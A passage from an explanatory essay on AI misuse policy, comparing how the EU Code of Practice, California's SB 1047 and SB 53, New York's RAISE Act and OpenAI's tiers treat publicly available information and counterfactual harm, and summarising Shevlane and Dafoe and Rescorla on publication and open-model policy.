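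The proposal is not ready to use. Its values for attack volumes, success rates and *s* are the researchers' illustrative assumptions, and they found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons. For AI that speeds up AI research, they instead propose checking whether a model pushes progress above the existing trend. That could bring back the moving baseline if companies kept updating the trend, because a gradual acceleration would come to look normal. For misuse, however, a shared comparison with a world without AI would stop companies from using one another's releases as an excuse, if somebody enforced it.

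### Laws and the exemption for public information

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a company skip some steps, such as independent external testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and the new model must not score higher on relevant tests or create materially different dangers.

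Under the Code, a company compares its model with one whose risks are acceptable, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals applies when a rival has released something dangerous. The Code also limits drift, because a newer reference model must have gone through a full assessment. A company can't compare model 10 with model 9, and model 9 with model 8, without ever doing a full assessment. It could still miss a 5% increase too small for its tests to detect.

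American state laws deal more directly with public information. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have excluded harm caused by information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

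The wording matters when a model combines public facts into new guidance. Suppose it collects sixty facts from journals in four fields, discards the outdated ones, arranges the rest in order and adapts them to one person's equipment and previous failures. Every fact is public, but nobody has published the resulting guidance. Similarly, anyone can read tax law, but people still pay accountants to work out which parts apply to them.

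Under SB 1047, the answer would have depended on what "information" meant. A company could have argued that the exemption applied because an ordinary person could look up each of the sixty facts. A prosecutor could have replied that no ordinary person could look up the guidance. SB 53 is clearer. The exemption probably doesn't apply, because sixty scattered facts are not "substantially similar" in form to a set of tailored instructions.

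SB 53 also improved the rule on sources. SB 1047 excluded only the large models it covered, so a company might have been able to cite a smaller model as proof that the information was already available. SB 53 also excludes small general-purpose models, so developers can't use one another's models as the baseline.

But the exemption sets no date by which the information must have been public. If somebody posts the model's guidance on a website, it becomes publicly available from a source other than an AI model. The next company whose model gives the same guidance could then claim the exemption. A court might reject that claim, but the wording could allow the baseline to rise as AI-written material spreads across the web.

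The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a different approach. It made a developer responsible for harm done by somebody else only if, among other conditions, the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in the harm. In the example, a lawyer could still point out that the sixty facts were public, but the court would have to consider how much the model had contributed by assembling them. New York later brought the act closer to California's law, and Anterola and colleagues give the same thresholds of deaths and damage for both.

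The case also tests OpenAI's tiers. The lowest biological tier covers models that gather public information "within distinct domains", even if they give step-by-step guidance. The next tier covers help that resembles talking to an expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find online or in manuals, and that lets the person solve problems. Guidance that combines four fields and responds to somebody's failures seems to belong in this higher tier, if it works. This is a sensible place for the line because a document can't answer questions about what went wrong.

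### Would attackers have learned it anyway?

Long before AI companies wrote these rules, security researchers were arguing about what attackers already knew. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses the term *counterfactual possession* for cases in which an attacker would have acquired the knowledge even if a researcher had not published it, for example by discovering it alone or learning it from other attackers. The more likely this is, the less harm publication does.

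Shevlane and Dafoe make an exception for the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same result. They think this should not count, and that a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They exclude the argument that a publication adds only a little to existing work for the same reason. In the example of the ten models, each company would have to consider the full rise of 12.6 percentage points instead of its own small share.

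This makes sense as a rule for a profession, because otherwise each member can use the others as an excuse. It is less convincing as advice to a company whose competitors ignore the rule. That company takes the whole loss from withholding its model and prevents only the last 1.6 points. The rule therefore works best with an agreement or a law that makes others follow it too.

The dispute that prompted the paper began in February 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. They showed that people with their training could copy the model, but most scammers don't have that training. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

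The people who gain most from a publication are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone": they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who is in this group depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps people who are nearly experts, while finished code helps people with much less skill. Breier and Hou's separate scores for the first attacker and the follower reflect the same difference.

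Shevlane and Dafoe also warned AI researchers against copying the habits of computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers have a good chance of finding a software flaw on their own, and a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is similarly hard to fix because it exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

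The comparison was more accurate in 2020 than it is now. Today's models can also find software flaws. Companies can repair those, so publishing this kind of AI work may help defenders, though voice impersonation by phone is still a problem.

### Policy once the ability has spread

Rescorla concludes that when capable models are already in wide use, restricting open models most likely can't prevent their misuse, and that policy should target the harm people do with them. Developers can't take back open models or stop users from removing their protections, and a criminal would ignore a ban.

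For hacking, this means giving money and guidance to hospitals, power companies and other critical services, and to widely used free software projects that no large company maintains. AI could also help by rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common security errors. Developers recently used AI to move Bun, a large program, to such a language in less than two weeks. Rescorla cautions that people can't easily review so much new code, so it is unclear whether the rewritten programs will be safer.

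For biological and chemical weapons, Rescorla recommends restricting the necessary materials and watching for suspicious attempts to buy them or to order dangerous agents from a laboratory. News organizations and governments could attach digital proof of origin to genuine photos and videos, and phone companies could do more to confirm who is calling. Nobody has to settle the baseline before taking these measures, which is a great advantage.

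The argument is weaker for abilities that have not spread yet. Last year's open models cannot be withdrawn, but that does not justify releasing a more dangerous one this year. Open models still lag behind the best closed ones, so restricting a new closed model can delay attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage before offensive abilities become widely available. How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders act. If a hospital needs nine months to replace vulnerable software, a twelve-month delay gives it enough time, but a six-month delay leaves it exposed for three months.

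Rescorla's conclusion also applies mainly to sophisticated and well-funded people, who can run an open model on their own computers. Casual users, such as many of those who made sexual images with Grok, probably wouldn't go to that trouble, so limits on a popular chatbot can matter for them even when a model without limits is free to download.
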